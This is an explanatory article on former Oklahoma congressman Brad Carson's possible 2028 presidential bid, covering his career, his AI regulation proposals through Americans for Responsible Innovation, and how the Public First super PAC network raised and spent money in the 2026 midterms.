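# Brad Carson's possible 2028 presidential run

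## The report and Carson's career

Brad Carson is an American lawyer and former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who leads groups that press for safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI). On November 13, 2026, POLITICO reported that he was likely to run for president in 2028. Carson, who is 59, served in the House of Representatives from 2001 to 2005, lost a race for the Senate, and later held senior civilian posts in the Army and the Pentagon under President Barack Obama. He was president of the University of Tulsa from 2021 to 2025. In 2024 he co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group. A year later he co-founded Public First Action, a nonprofit whose allied political committees back candidates who favor AI safeguards.

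### What POLITICO reported

POLITICO based its story on two unnamed people familiar with Carson's plans. They said he would probably enter the race but had not made a final decision, according to The News International's summary of the story, *AI safety advocate Brad Carson weighs White House run in 2028*. One person familiar with the plans called the idea a "keyhole shot," presumably meaning a shot through a very small opening. Few Americans know who Carson is, and he has been out of elected office since January 2005, but wealthy donors who worry about AI are encouraging him to run.

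Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026), published the same evening, reproduces part of POLITICO's text. It calls Carson a "blue dog" Democrat, a label for the party's conservative wing, and links his interest to the confidence AI safety advocates drew from the November midterms.

Both accounts repeat POLITICO's reporting, so they add no independent confirmation. Carson has not decided whether to run, and "likely" is a forecast by people close enough to him to know his thinking. They may also want the story in print, since allies of a possible candidate sometimes talk to reporters to see how donors and rivals react. Nothing public shows that this happened here, but because it could have, the report is good evidence of serious interest and weaker evidence of a coming campaign.

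By early December 2026, Carson had not announced a run, and no filing or denial from him had appeared in the news. His latest known comment on the race came before the report, in a January 2026 Roll Call article, *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI*. Asked who he hoped would run for president in 2028, he answered, "A Democrat who can win," and declined to suggest names.

### Some terms

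An American party chooses its presidential nominee through primaries, a series of state elections in the first half of the election year. A few states instead hold caucuses, or local party meetings. Each state's results determine how many delegates each candidate gets at the national convention, and a candidate needs a majority of delegates to win the nomination. Under long-standing Democratic rules, a candidate generally needs 15 percent of the vote in a state or congressional district to win any delegates there. A little-known candidate can therefore collect a fair number of votes across the country and win no delegates. A candidate can also receive the most votes nationally and lose the nomination. In 2008, by one count, Hillary Clinton received about 270,000 more primary votes than Barack Obama, who became the nominee.

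AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI, including the loss of human control over very capable systems. Much of its early funding came from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, describes how the movement grew in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, taking up causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. AI became a major concern, especially among its "longtermists," who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. The movement's reputation suffered when its standard bearer, Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was convicted of fraud.

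By September 2026, effective altruism had also become a target for the Trump administration. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, placed groups linked to the movement in what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex." According to Scribner, the administration argues that the movement's view of AI would leave the United States behind China. A Carson campaign would probably attract the same attack, since some donors to his political network have ties to the movement. It is less clear whether the attack would hurt him in a Democratic primary, since Democratic voters may not hold the Trump administration's dislike against a candidate.

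That network combines two kinds of organization. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must name its donors and may not coordinate its spending with candidates. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may do some political work and generally need not name its donors. If a donor gives to such a nonprofit and it passes the money to a super PAC, voters see only the nonprofit's name. Critics call this dark money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* uses the term for Public First Action and notes the irony that the group asks AI companies for transparency.

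### Oklahoma, Congress and the 2004 defeat

Carson is an enrolled citizen of the Cherokee Nation. His father worked for the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and the family lived in Native American communities in Nevada, Arizona, Kansas and North Carolina before Carson moved back to Oklahoma as a teenager. He graduated from Baylor University, won a Rhodes Scholarship to Oxford, and finished at the top of his law school class at the University of Oklahoma in 1994. After a few years at an Oklahoma law firm, he went to the Pentagon as a White House Fellow and worked as a special assistant to the secretary of defense.

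In 2000 Carson ran for the House in Oklahoma's 2nd district, in the northeast of the state. He beat the chairman of the state House's appropriations committee in the Democratic primary, then won the general election with 55 percent of the vote to Republican Andy Ewing's 42 percent. Two years later he won 74 percent. Oklahoma had redrawn the district between the two elections, making it much friendlier to a Democrat, though some of the increase may also have come from Carson, a moderate, winning over a conservative district.

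Republican Josh Brecheen won the seat in 2024 with 74 percent of the vote, the same share Carson received in 2002, according to Roll Call. Carson does not think a Democrat could repeat his victories there now; he told Roll Call it "would take a 10-year reclamation effort." His supporters can fairly say that he has won votes in places where Democrats now lose badly, but those elections were more than two decades ago, and the district's boundaries and voting habits have both changed since.

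In Congress, Carson belonged to the Blue Dog Coalition, a group of conservative House Democrats. On October 10, 2002, he was one of 81 House Democrats who voted to authorize the invasion of Iraq, while most of the party's House members voted no. Obama used Clinton's support for the war against her in the 2008 primaries, and Carson's rivals could try something similar. Carson could respond that he later served in that war, which few politicians can say.

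Carson gave up his House seat in 2004 to run for the Senate after the Republican incumbent, Don Nickles, decided to retire. He lost by 53 percent to 41 to Tom Coburn, a Republican who had held the same House seat before him, with an independent taking most of the rest. But in Oklahoma Carson ran 7 points ahead of John Kerry, the Democratic presidential nominee, and the election analyst Stuart Rothenberg called his campaign the best-run in the country that year.

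Soon afterwards he wrote an essay about the loss for The New Republic, describing a visit to an Oklahoma Baptist church that fiercely opposed abortion. "The culture war is real," he wrote, arguing that it was more about modernity itself than about any one policy. Carson told Roll Call that the piece was controversial in some circles at the time and that he now considers it "fairly prescient." He still thinks Democrats lose much of the country because voters there doubt that the party shares their values.

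### Iraq and the Pentagon

After a teaching fellowship at Harvard, Carson became chief executive of Cherokee Nation Businesses, the tribe's commercial arm, which had thousands of employees. He left in December 2008 to deploy as a Navy intelligence officer. He led weapons intelligence teams attached to an Army bomb disposal battalion in Iraq's nine southern provinces. The teams examined bomb sites, weapons caches and smuggling routes to learn who was building improvised explosives and how. He received the Bronze Star and has called the deployment his favorite job.

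Carson endorsed Obama for president in 2006, and Obama later brought him into government. The Senate confirmed him as the Army's general counsel, its chief lawyer, in December 2011 and as under secretary, its second-ranking civilian, in February 2014. In that post he oversaw the preparation of a budget of more than $150 billion. He also formally apologized to Iraq veterans for the Army's mishandling of their exposure to chemical weapons.

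Carson drew the most serious criticism on his record in his third post, as acting under secretary of defense for personnel and readiness. He took the job in April 2015 and took charge of "Force of the Future," a plan by Defense Secretary Ash Carter to change how the military recruits, promotes and keeps people. Carter and Carson wanted the services to compete better with private employers. Early ideas included mid-career sabbaticals and an end to "up or out," the rule under which officers who fail to win promotion must leave. Carter first proposed a milder version. A second package, announced in early 2016, offered up to 12 weeks of maternity leave, longer hours at military child care centers, and payment for active-duty troops to freeze their eggs and sperm. Stars and Stripes' *Force of the Future might survive attack on its architect* gives the package's estimated cost as $385 million over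 five years.

Carson needed Senate confirmation to hold the job permanently, and his hearing on February 25, 2016, went very badly. McCain (2016), in *Opening Statement of U.S. Senator John McCain*, complained that the Pentagon had never given his Armed Services Committee any information about the proposals, despite repeated requests. He called them "solutions in search of a problem" and an "outrageous waste" of time and money. He also asked why the Pentagon wanted costly benefits to retain people when the Army was pushing out 3,000 captains who would have chosen to stay. Military Times (2016) reported that McCain accused Carson of lying on several occasions, and that another Republican, Mike Lee, objected to efforts to make the military more "progressive." Carson replied that the plan would keep talented people from leaving for better-paid, more comfortable civilian work.

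McCain also said that Carson had been breaking the law since about July 8, 2015. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act limits who may temporarily fill a post that requires Senate confirmation, and in August 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that a person nominated for such a post generally could not also fill it on an acting basis. Carson answered that there had been "no legal question at all" under the usual reading of the act when he took the job, and that he had given up the acting title when the department asked. The department moved him to acting principal deputy in November. McCain thought the new title changed little, since Carson still exercised the powers of the old one.

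Of these charges, the legal one seems the weakest mark against Carson personally, at least for the months before the ruling. His defense is harder to accept for the months after it. Senator Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Carson's state, said employees had described a hostile work environment in Carson's office. This complaint is difficult to assess because, according to Stars and Stripes, Inhofe gave no details. Carson objected strenuously, said he had never heard the allegation, and agreed to a formal assessment of morale and leadership in the office. Inhofe said he would hold up any vote until the assessment was done.

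The complaint about consultation looks more substantial. Many of the larger reforms needed legislation, so the committee's cooperation was essential, but its chairman said he had not been kept informed. Some of the blame belongs to the department and to Carter. Senators also charged that Carson had shut out uniformed commanders, which he denied, saying they had been "very engaged." Carson resigned in the spring of 2016 without a confirmation vote. The reforms he designed fared better, and Stars and Stripes reported that no senator at the hearing vigorously attacked or threatened to reverse any measure Carter had already put in place. In a Democratic primary, Carson could present longer parental leave as an achievement, but opponents would more likely ask whether he can win support in Congress.

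### Tulsa and the return to politics

Carson taught public policy at the University of Virginia from 2017 and became president of the University of Tulsa in July 2021. Under him, Tulsa opened an honors college centered on literature and philosophy and restored undergraduate degrees in philosophy, religion and music. AI was a major reason for these changes. Carson told Roll Call that it would soon displace much of the work people do for a living, leaving them with older questions about what a good life is. He called this view of the humanities "a bit unfashionable." He co-founded ARI while still at Tulsa and left the university in May 2025 to run it full time.

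AI has been his main public cause since then, but he might run on other issues too. In the same interview he predicted that Democrats would sometimes win the presidency but struggle to win the Senate and House, because their message does not reach enough of the country. He wanted the party to focus on the working class. He said promises about electricity bills might win some races, but candidates also have to convince voters "that you're fundamentally like them."

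## What Carson wants done about AI

Carson has worked out most of his AI policies through ARI, which he founded with the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend. The group lobbies Congress, organizes coalition letters and writes policy proposals, and its staff includes several Republicans. It began with fairly modest causes, such as more funding for the Commerce Department and a law requiring social media platforms to remove intimate deepfakes. By August 2026 it wanted federal examiners to inspect the leading AI companies much as they inspect the largest banks.

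In March 2026, the journalist Chuck Todd asked Carson who funds his AI advocacy (the Chuck Toddcast, *Interview Only w/Brad Carson*, 2026). Carson named the Packard Foundation, Omidyar (the philanthropy of eBay's founder) and Coefficient Giving, whose main backer is a co-founder of Facebook. He said ARI takes no corporate money, though some of its individual donors work at AI companies. He also helps run the Public First network, which does take money from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and he admitted to "a bit of a tension" there.

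Carson told Todd that ARI had always held its view on state laws, and ARI was indeed already fighting for those laws in spring 2025, before the network existed. ARI has also criticized Anthropic. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which ARI wrote in summer 2026, says that all three leading developers had walked back or worked around their own safety commitments.

Carson has no campaign platform, so ARI's proposals are the best guide to what he might run on. His staff wrote most of them, and he may not hold to every detail.

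### Steering AI and competing with China

Carson thinks people can steer AI, contrary to the argument that rules are futile because if one company or country holds back, another will go ahead. He gives two examples. The first is a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California, where biologists discussed recombinant DNA, a new technique for combining genes from different organisms. They had already put off some experiments, and they agreed on precautions that shaped federal guidelines the next year. The second is the West's control of advanced computer chips.

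Asilomar is the weaker precedent. The biologists were a small community that depended heavily on government grants, and few stood to lose a fortune by waiting. AI companies have investors and rivals, which makes waiting harder. Controlling chips would give governments a more reliable way to limit AI, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of them and only a few companies can make the necessary equipment.

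In his May talk *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, Carson (2025) cited experts who think even a rich state with brilliant engineers would need 15 or 20 years to copy that supply chain. He said he could not judge whether they were right. He still favors export controls, which require companies to get a Commerce Department license before selling certain chips abroad. Companies that ship without one risk fines or prosecution. He told Roll Call that the United States shouldn't sell its best chips to China, but he has not specified which chips count as "best".

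Opponents of regulation reply that safety rules at home would hand the lead to China. Carson answered in *The Numbers Behind the AI Revolution* (It's Numbers Game, 2025) that people who talk about a race rarely explain where it ends. He said past arms races mostly brought excessive spending and many deaths, and he wanted the United States and China to cooperate at times.

In the same interview, though, he said China would probably have very advanced AI shortly after the United States, whatever Washington did. That is hard to reconcile with a 15-year lead in chips, which would give the country time to work on safety. If China is close behind, the objection is much stronger, and Carson has to show that his rules would delay American companies only slightly.

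### Testing, and what happens when a model fails

Carson complained to Todd that a company could release a model capable of helping someone make a bioweapon, and that no law even required it to test for this. He wanted companies to run such tests and report the results to the Commerce or Energy Department, and to be banned from releasing models that failed. On another podcast, Coruzant Technologies' *Brad Carson Podcast Transcript*, he also wanted tests for whether a model produces child sexual abuse material or coaches children into self-harm.

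Part of this complaint became outdated in June 2026, when, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. ARI objected that the government was doing this without published criteria.

ARI's alternative is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law. It would cover a company that has spent at least $100 million on training AI in the past year and has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Only a handful of developers meet both conditions. Each would have to publish a safety framework dealing with five dangers:

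- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns
- the automation of AI research
- AI that acts outside human control

For each danger, the company would explain how it tests its models, what result would force it to act, and when it would notify the government. Some state laws already make developers publish safety frameworks, but no regulator decides whether the frameworks are adequate. Under ARI's plan, a federal regulator would set minimum standards. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the company's practices, and public protection could never drop below the level of the previous review.

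A company that failed to meet the requirements would face penalties, though ARI gives no amounts and leaves Congress to choose the agency. Each company would have to specify in its own framework when it must stop developing or deploying a model. In an emergency, designated senior officials could order an immediate halt or recall. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that had begun or was imminent.

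These rules cover a model's design as well as its use, which Carson called for in November 2025 in *Brad Carson*, an episode of the podcast The Road to Accountable AI. The usual alternative is to punish whoever misuses an AI system but not its developer. That does little about a dangerous model that the developer runs only inside the company, so ARI would have examiners test internal models too. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their AI research is done by AI and how much of that work people check. They would have to report major changes within four business days.

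The 10²⁶ threshold is a weakness. In his May 2025 talk, Carson asked whether rules based on training still make sense when models use more and more computing power to answer questions after training. ARI concedes that efficient methods may let smaller training runs match the leading models, and wants the regulator to revise the threshold regularly. But the rules cover only developers that meet both conditions, so one that matched the leading models with a training run below the threshold would escape them until the regulator revised it.

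Critics of regulation also worry about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk is high in AI because most of the expertise is inside the companies. ARI would let the companies advise on standards but not write them. If private auditors eventually took on some of the work, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could depend too heavily on one client. The plan would also rotate examiners and restrict them from taking jobs at the companies they examine.

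This is decent protection against a captured auditor. It would do less against a president who appointed a lenient regulator, although the ban on weakening protections would help. The agency would also need engineers who can earn very high salaries elsewhere, and Carson wants the government to pay them accordingly. At the Pentagon, he made a similar case for competing with private employers, and senators were hard on him for it.

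Carson has not backed a general pause in AI development or a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He told Todd that he was not arguing that "AI should be prohibited" and did not want to "kill the golden goose." Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would impose both a ban and a pause, and Carson has taken no known public position on it. His own plan would still let the government stop a particular company, possibly for a long time, if the company could not show that its safeguards worked.

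### Letting people sue

Carson's other main tool is liability. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) told a Senate committee on March 18 that Congress was about to repeat the mistake of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In a 1997 case, *Zeran v. America Online*, a federal appeals court read the law so broadly that it protected companies even when they knew about specific harmful posts. Later rulings extended that protection to product design and to the algorithms that promote content. Carson said families had lost the chance to have their cases heard as a result, and Congress has found the law nearly impossible to change.

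Carson argued that Section 230 does not protect a chatbot's answers. The law covers content that someone else provides, whereas an AI company chooses the training data, trains the model and sets the conditions under which it runs. He urged Congress to pass a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin that would make this explicit. A website that only hosts its users' AI-made posts could keep its protection.

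This would treat a chatbot more like other products. A family that blamed one for a child's death could sue its developer for damages under state law, and judges would work out the standards case by case. Carson also suggested mandatory insurance, priced according to a system's capability and risk, so that careless developers would pay more. He left open what a victim would have to prove, and suggested that agencies could set different liability standards for different levels of risk.

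Carson has not been entirely consistent about whether companies that follow the rules should get legal protection. In March he said a federal law could offer developers that pass an outside review "safe harbors" from some liability. By August ARI had ruled out safe harbors, and its blueprint gives developers no immunity for following the rules. The later position fits his warnings about Section 230 better, but it gives companies one less reason to support the law.

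A lawsuit can compensate a family harmed by a chatbot, but no developer or insurer could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic. For harm on that scale, Carson's program depends on the testing.

### The fight over state laws

Carson has spent much of his time at ARI fighting federal preemption of state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models or automated decisions, including laws already in force. ARI helped gather signatures against the moratorium from more than 360 state legislators of both parties, and the Senate removed it from the bill that July.

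Supporters tried again with the annual defense bill and failed. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to sue states with certain AI laws or withhold money from them. In 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws and to avoid creating "open-ended" liability for harm to children, according to *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Carson called the proposal "an abdication of responsibility" in an op-ed that ARI publicized.

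The best argument for preemption is that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and that California could end up setting the rules for the whole country. Ryan Girdusky, the conservative host of It's a Numbers Game, put a version of this to Carson in June 2025, though Girdusky doubted the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Carson partly agreed with the argument. He said a uniform federal system would be best and state experiments second best, while a moratorium with no federal rules would be "the worst of all possible worlds." Having served in Congress, he doubted that it would pass federal rules.

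He also pointed out that many of the threatened laws have nothing to do with the most advanced models. His favorite example comes from renewing his Washington Post subscription, when he saw a notice that an algorithm had used his data to set the price. He lives in Oklahoma, and he said he saw the notice only because New York requires one. The example supports his case for state laws, but it also supports his opponents' complaint that one state's law can change how a company treats customers in another.

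In 2026, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combined preemption of state AI rules with federal requirements. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* praised the bill's approach to outside audits. But according to ARI's *In the News*, ARI helped organize a letter against the bill's preemption measure, signed by more than 200 state lawmakers. In September, ARI launched a campaign for AI laws in all 50 states.

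ARI would accept only narrow preemption. Under its August blueprint, a company that met a federal rule would also satisfy a state rule covering the same conduct, provided the federal rule was at least as protective. States could still pass stricter rules. This is quite different from the uniform system Carson preferred in 2025. It would spare companies some duplicate paperwork, but they could still face tougher laws that differ from state to state. Carson would have to argue that this is worth accepting so that states can act when Congress doesn't.

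### Present harms and loss of control

Carson increasingly thinks the harm AI does today is connected to the risk of future systems escaping human control, though people who worry about AI often focus on one or the other. He told Roll Call that biased algorithms, dangers to children and students' reliance on chatbots all damage democracy and people's ability to think clearly about the future. Weakened institutions would then be worse at dealing with "misaligned" AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

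In his May 2025 talk, Carson also said that policymakers neglect two older kinds of AI because chatbots are more exciting. Recommendation systems choose much of what people read and watch, while predictive systems help decide who gets credit or which families child welfare officials investigate. Carson said the predictive systems hardly do better than human judgment. He argued that if these older systems weaken democracy, regulating the most advanced models will become harder.

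The connection is plausible, but Carson offers little evidence for it, and a country could protect children from chatbots while doing nothing about the risk of losing control of AI. Making the connection is also politically useful, because parents who have never heard of misalignment may support the same candidates and regulators as people who fear it.

### Jobs and the gains from AI

In June 2025 Carson said AI might be able to do half of white-collar work within five to seven years, with robots later threatening manual jobs. He acknowledges the standard reply that new technology has always created new work, but thinks this time may be different because AI companies openly aim to build systems that can do nearly everything people do. His view of what could follow draws on his old congressional district, where he said in his May 2025 talk that light manufacturing moved abroad and left communities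 with severe opioid and methamphetamine problems.

He argues that the public must share in AI's "bounty" or the social fabric may tear, but his program is least developed on how to share it. He has not set out a tax on AI profits, a public dividend or a guaranteed income, and he told Girdusky there was "no easy answer." ARI has supported workforce bills and organized a letter in which 40 economists asked the government to collect better data on AI and jobs. Carson also wants data centers to pay their own way so that they don't raise household electricity bills. These are reasonable first steps, but voters who lost jobs to AI would want a fuller plan from a presidential candidate.

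### Military AI and Carson's open questions

Carson is skeptical of some grand claims about AI in war. In the May 2025 talk he summed up the prospects for a military revolution as "not yet and maybe never" and called the Pentagon's enthusiasm a bit of a fad. He said AI can sift vast amounts of intelligence, but he would not rely on it for decisions in the chaos of battle. He compared Ukraine's drones to improvised bombs, a weapon he knew from Iraq, and said even Israel's use of AI to pick thousands of targets had not changed the nature of war.

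He sounded different in March 2026, when he told Todd that AI would transform military power and that the government had almost no visibility into the companies building it. He may have changed his mind as the models improved, or he may hold both views, since a technology can make an army much stronger without changing what war is like. He was particularly alarmed that the Pentagon was adopting Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which he considered the least reliable of the major models.

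ARI's *The New Iron Triangle* proposed that Congress require military AI systems to pass a reliability certification before the armed forces use them in operations, just as aircraft must be certified airworthy before they fly. ARI left open who would run the tests.

The May 2025 talk took its title from 14 questions that Carson said he could not yet answer. Several bear directly on his policies. He asked what it means to align AI with human values when people disagree about those values and he doubts that general moral principles exist. He also asked whether AI could make the oceans "transparent," exposing the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and why economists disagree so sharply about AI's effect on jobs.

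Carson has used bioweapons as a main example of why AI needs mandatory testing. Less than a year earlier, he had asked an audience why terrorists almost never use biological or chemical weapons. Carson, who used to teach a course on terrorism, answered that simpler methods work better. The September 11 attacks cost about $500,000, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a billion dollars and skilled recruits and killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. His two positions are compatible if AI makes such weapons much easier to build, and he told Todd that most leading models already outperformed virologists with doctorates. But he had left open whether terrorists would then want to use these weapons.

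Carson was more confident in his predictions about energy. He estimated that AI data centers might soon need as much additional power as 75 nuclear reactors produce. He doubted that the country could build that much capacity in five or six years, and said he had bet a friend that it would not.

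## How the Public First network raises and moves money

Carson set up the network in late 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. They were responding to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that AI investors and executives had launched that August with about $100 million behind it. In a press release quoted in Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, Carson and Stewart promised to oppose "those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation." They expected to have less money than their opponents. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Carson argued that they also needed less because most voters already wanted safeguards.

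### Leading the Future and the crypto model

Leading the Future's largest backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Brockman's wife Anna, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity have also donated. The Brockmans give as individuals, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms.

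The network copies Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Fairshake built up a huge fund, then used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter crypto rules and reward friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 it helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Congress has since passed a major law on stablecoins, digital coins that track a currency such as the dollar. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) treats the law as a result of Fairshake's spending, though such a link is hard to prove for any single law. The method doesn't require winning every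 race, because many lawmakers who have seen a few colleagues lose will avoid a fight with the industry, even if the super PAC spends nothing on them.

Some of the same people run Leading the Future and the crypto campaign. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake and once worked for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. The other, Zac Moffatt, heads Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm with a large role in the crypto campaign, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

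Leading the Future wants one set of fairly light national rules instead of differing state laws. Its leaders say heavier regulation would cost American jobs and let China take the lead. They deny opposing all regulation, and Vlasto told CNBC the network supported the final form of New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. But the network spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state assembly member running for Congress, who had pushed for a stronger version of the law.

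Carson told CNBC that he too could accept preemption if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, so the two networks disagree mainly about how strict national rules must be before they override state laws.

Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 and, by April 2026, more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. But Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* summarizes federal filings showing that the lead super PAC had received only about $76 million by October 14. The larger totals probably include pledges and money held by affiliates.

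Of the $76 million the super PAC raised, more than $50 million came in 2025 and another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, so almost none came in the six months after March. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave all of the first-quarter money. In September Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites The New York Times.

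### From donor to advertisement

Leading the Future starts with a super PAC, which has to name its donors. Public First starts with a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't. Three super PACs work alongside the nonprofit:

- Public First, which can support either party
- Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats
- Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans

Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a database of political spending.

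Public First Action can spend donations on staff, polling or advertisements about AI policy. It can also spend some on elections, but tax rules prohibit it from making political work its primary activity. Lawyers usually take this to mean that political work must make up less than half of its spending.

Educational ads can be hard to distinguish from political ones. One Public First Action ad said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urged viewers to call and ask him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." As Transformer pointed out, the ad may not have counted as political activity under the tax rules because it didn't tell anyone how to vote. Most viewers would still have taken it as praise for Gottheimer.

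If the nonprofit, Public First Action, passes the $1 million to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the donor, date and amount to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). By the autumn of 2026, Jobs and Democracy had reported receiving $15.4 million from the nonprofit, Defending Our Values $7.9 million and Public First $1 million, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The transfers began with $50,000 on December 24, 2025, and $5.5 million moved in eight days in February 2026, according to Citation Needed.

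The super PAC called Public First buys little advertising itself. It had raised about $4.9 million by September 30 and sent $4.3 million of that to the network's other two super PACs, nearly all of it to Jobs and Democracy. Adding up the three super PACs' receipts therefore counts some of the same dollars twice. The same double counting can occur with Leading the Future, which gave $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Leading the Future reported no candidate advertising of its own.

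In the last step, a super PAC buys advertising for or against a candidate. It must put its name on the advertisement and report the purchase to the FEC, often within a day or two.

The super PACs' names do not mention AI, and neither do most of their advertisements. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns in the midterms and found that AI often went unmentioned. In Texas, Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz with a message friendly to President Trump, while Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred with one critical of him. Leading the Future's affiliates did much the same. The Texas Tribune described an American Mission advertisement that called a candidate a "MAGA warrior" and whose closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment to "defeat China."

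Using separate super PACs makes this easier, since each can talk to its own party's voters in their own terms. But the practice conflicts with one of the better arguments for founding the network. danieleth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that a public fight between two large networks would make AI matter more to people when they vote. Politicians would then listen more to voters, who favor regulation, and less to donors. An advertisement about Trump doesn't make AI matter more to the people who see it, so the effect would have to come through news coverage of the spending or through politicians noticing who paid.

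### Named donors and the size of the fund

People who want to give openly can give straight to a super PAC. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave Public First $1 million on May 4, 2026. The super PAC can spend that money for or against candidates, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) noted. Four of Amodei's technical staff followed within four days in June:

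- Peter Lofgren, $999,900
- Shauna Kravec, $500,000
- Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company, $400,000
- Nicholas Joseph, $250,000

Lofgren, Leike and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had also given earlier in the year. Cohen's $500,000 made him the largest named individual donor at the time. He told Transformer that Leading the Future had motivated him in particular, and that he wanted to "counteract as much of that as I can."

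These personal gifts are large, but they supplied only a small part of the network's election money. Public First Action put $24.3 million into the three super PACs, while individuals gave roughly $4 million directly to Public First. Even counting smaller direct gifts to the two partisan super PACs, well over four-fifths of the money came through Public First Action.

This arrangement also makes the network look poorer than it is, because Public First keeps its reserves in the nonprofit and moves them when they are needed for a race. Carson said in April that the nonprofit had more than $50 million on hand. At the end of June, the network's three super PACs together held about $2.1 million, while Leading the Future held $31.5 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded from the filings that safety groups were "far behind industry fundraising."

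Public First Action said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Bores had just lost the New York primary, and the group's organizers attributed the fundraising to anger at industry spending against candidates who favor regulation.

Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so about $60 million must have come from others. A second gift from the company in July would have taken the total past $100 million. The group has never published a breakdown, and in April it would not say how much of its money it could spend on elections.

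After the election, Public First put its midterm spending at more than $63 million, while Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Carson had always described his side as the poorer one, but it spent more by these figures, which are only roughly comparable. Citation Needed found only $23.3 million in reported spending by Public First for and against federal candidates, though its count may not run to Election Day. Late purchases, state races and policy advertisements could account for the rest of the $63 million.

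If the group raised over $100 million and spent $63 million on the midterms, it may have tens of millions left. It also has to pay for staff and lobbying, and some of the remainder could be Anthropic's money, which comes with conditions.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, $20 million, on February 12, 2026. The company said it would support public education about AI and complained that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing this kind of work (Anthropic, 2026). It did not say that the group couldn't spend the money on elections, and reporters assumed that it could. Birnbaum made this assumption in the headline *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, and many other outlets did the same.

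Two months later, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had publicly corrected this. Transformer asked at that point whether the gift complied with the federal ban on political contributions by government contractors. A spokesperson then said that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections." The contractor ban is a plausible reason for the restriction.

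Transformer argued that the misunderstanding had helped Public First by making it look like a serious rival to Leading the Future without having to spend Anthropic's money. The misunderstanding may also have attracted other donors and made politicians feel safer supporting regulation. Transformer was wrong to suggest that the network might be "a paper tiger," since the group found other people to pay for its campaigns, but it was right that the public had a false picture for two months.

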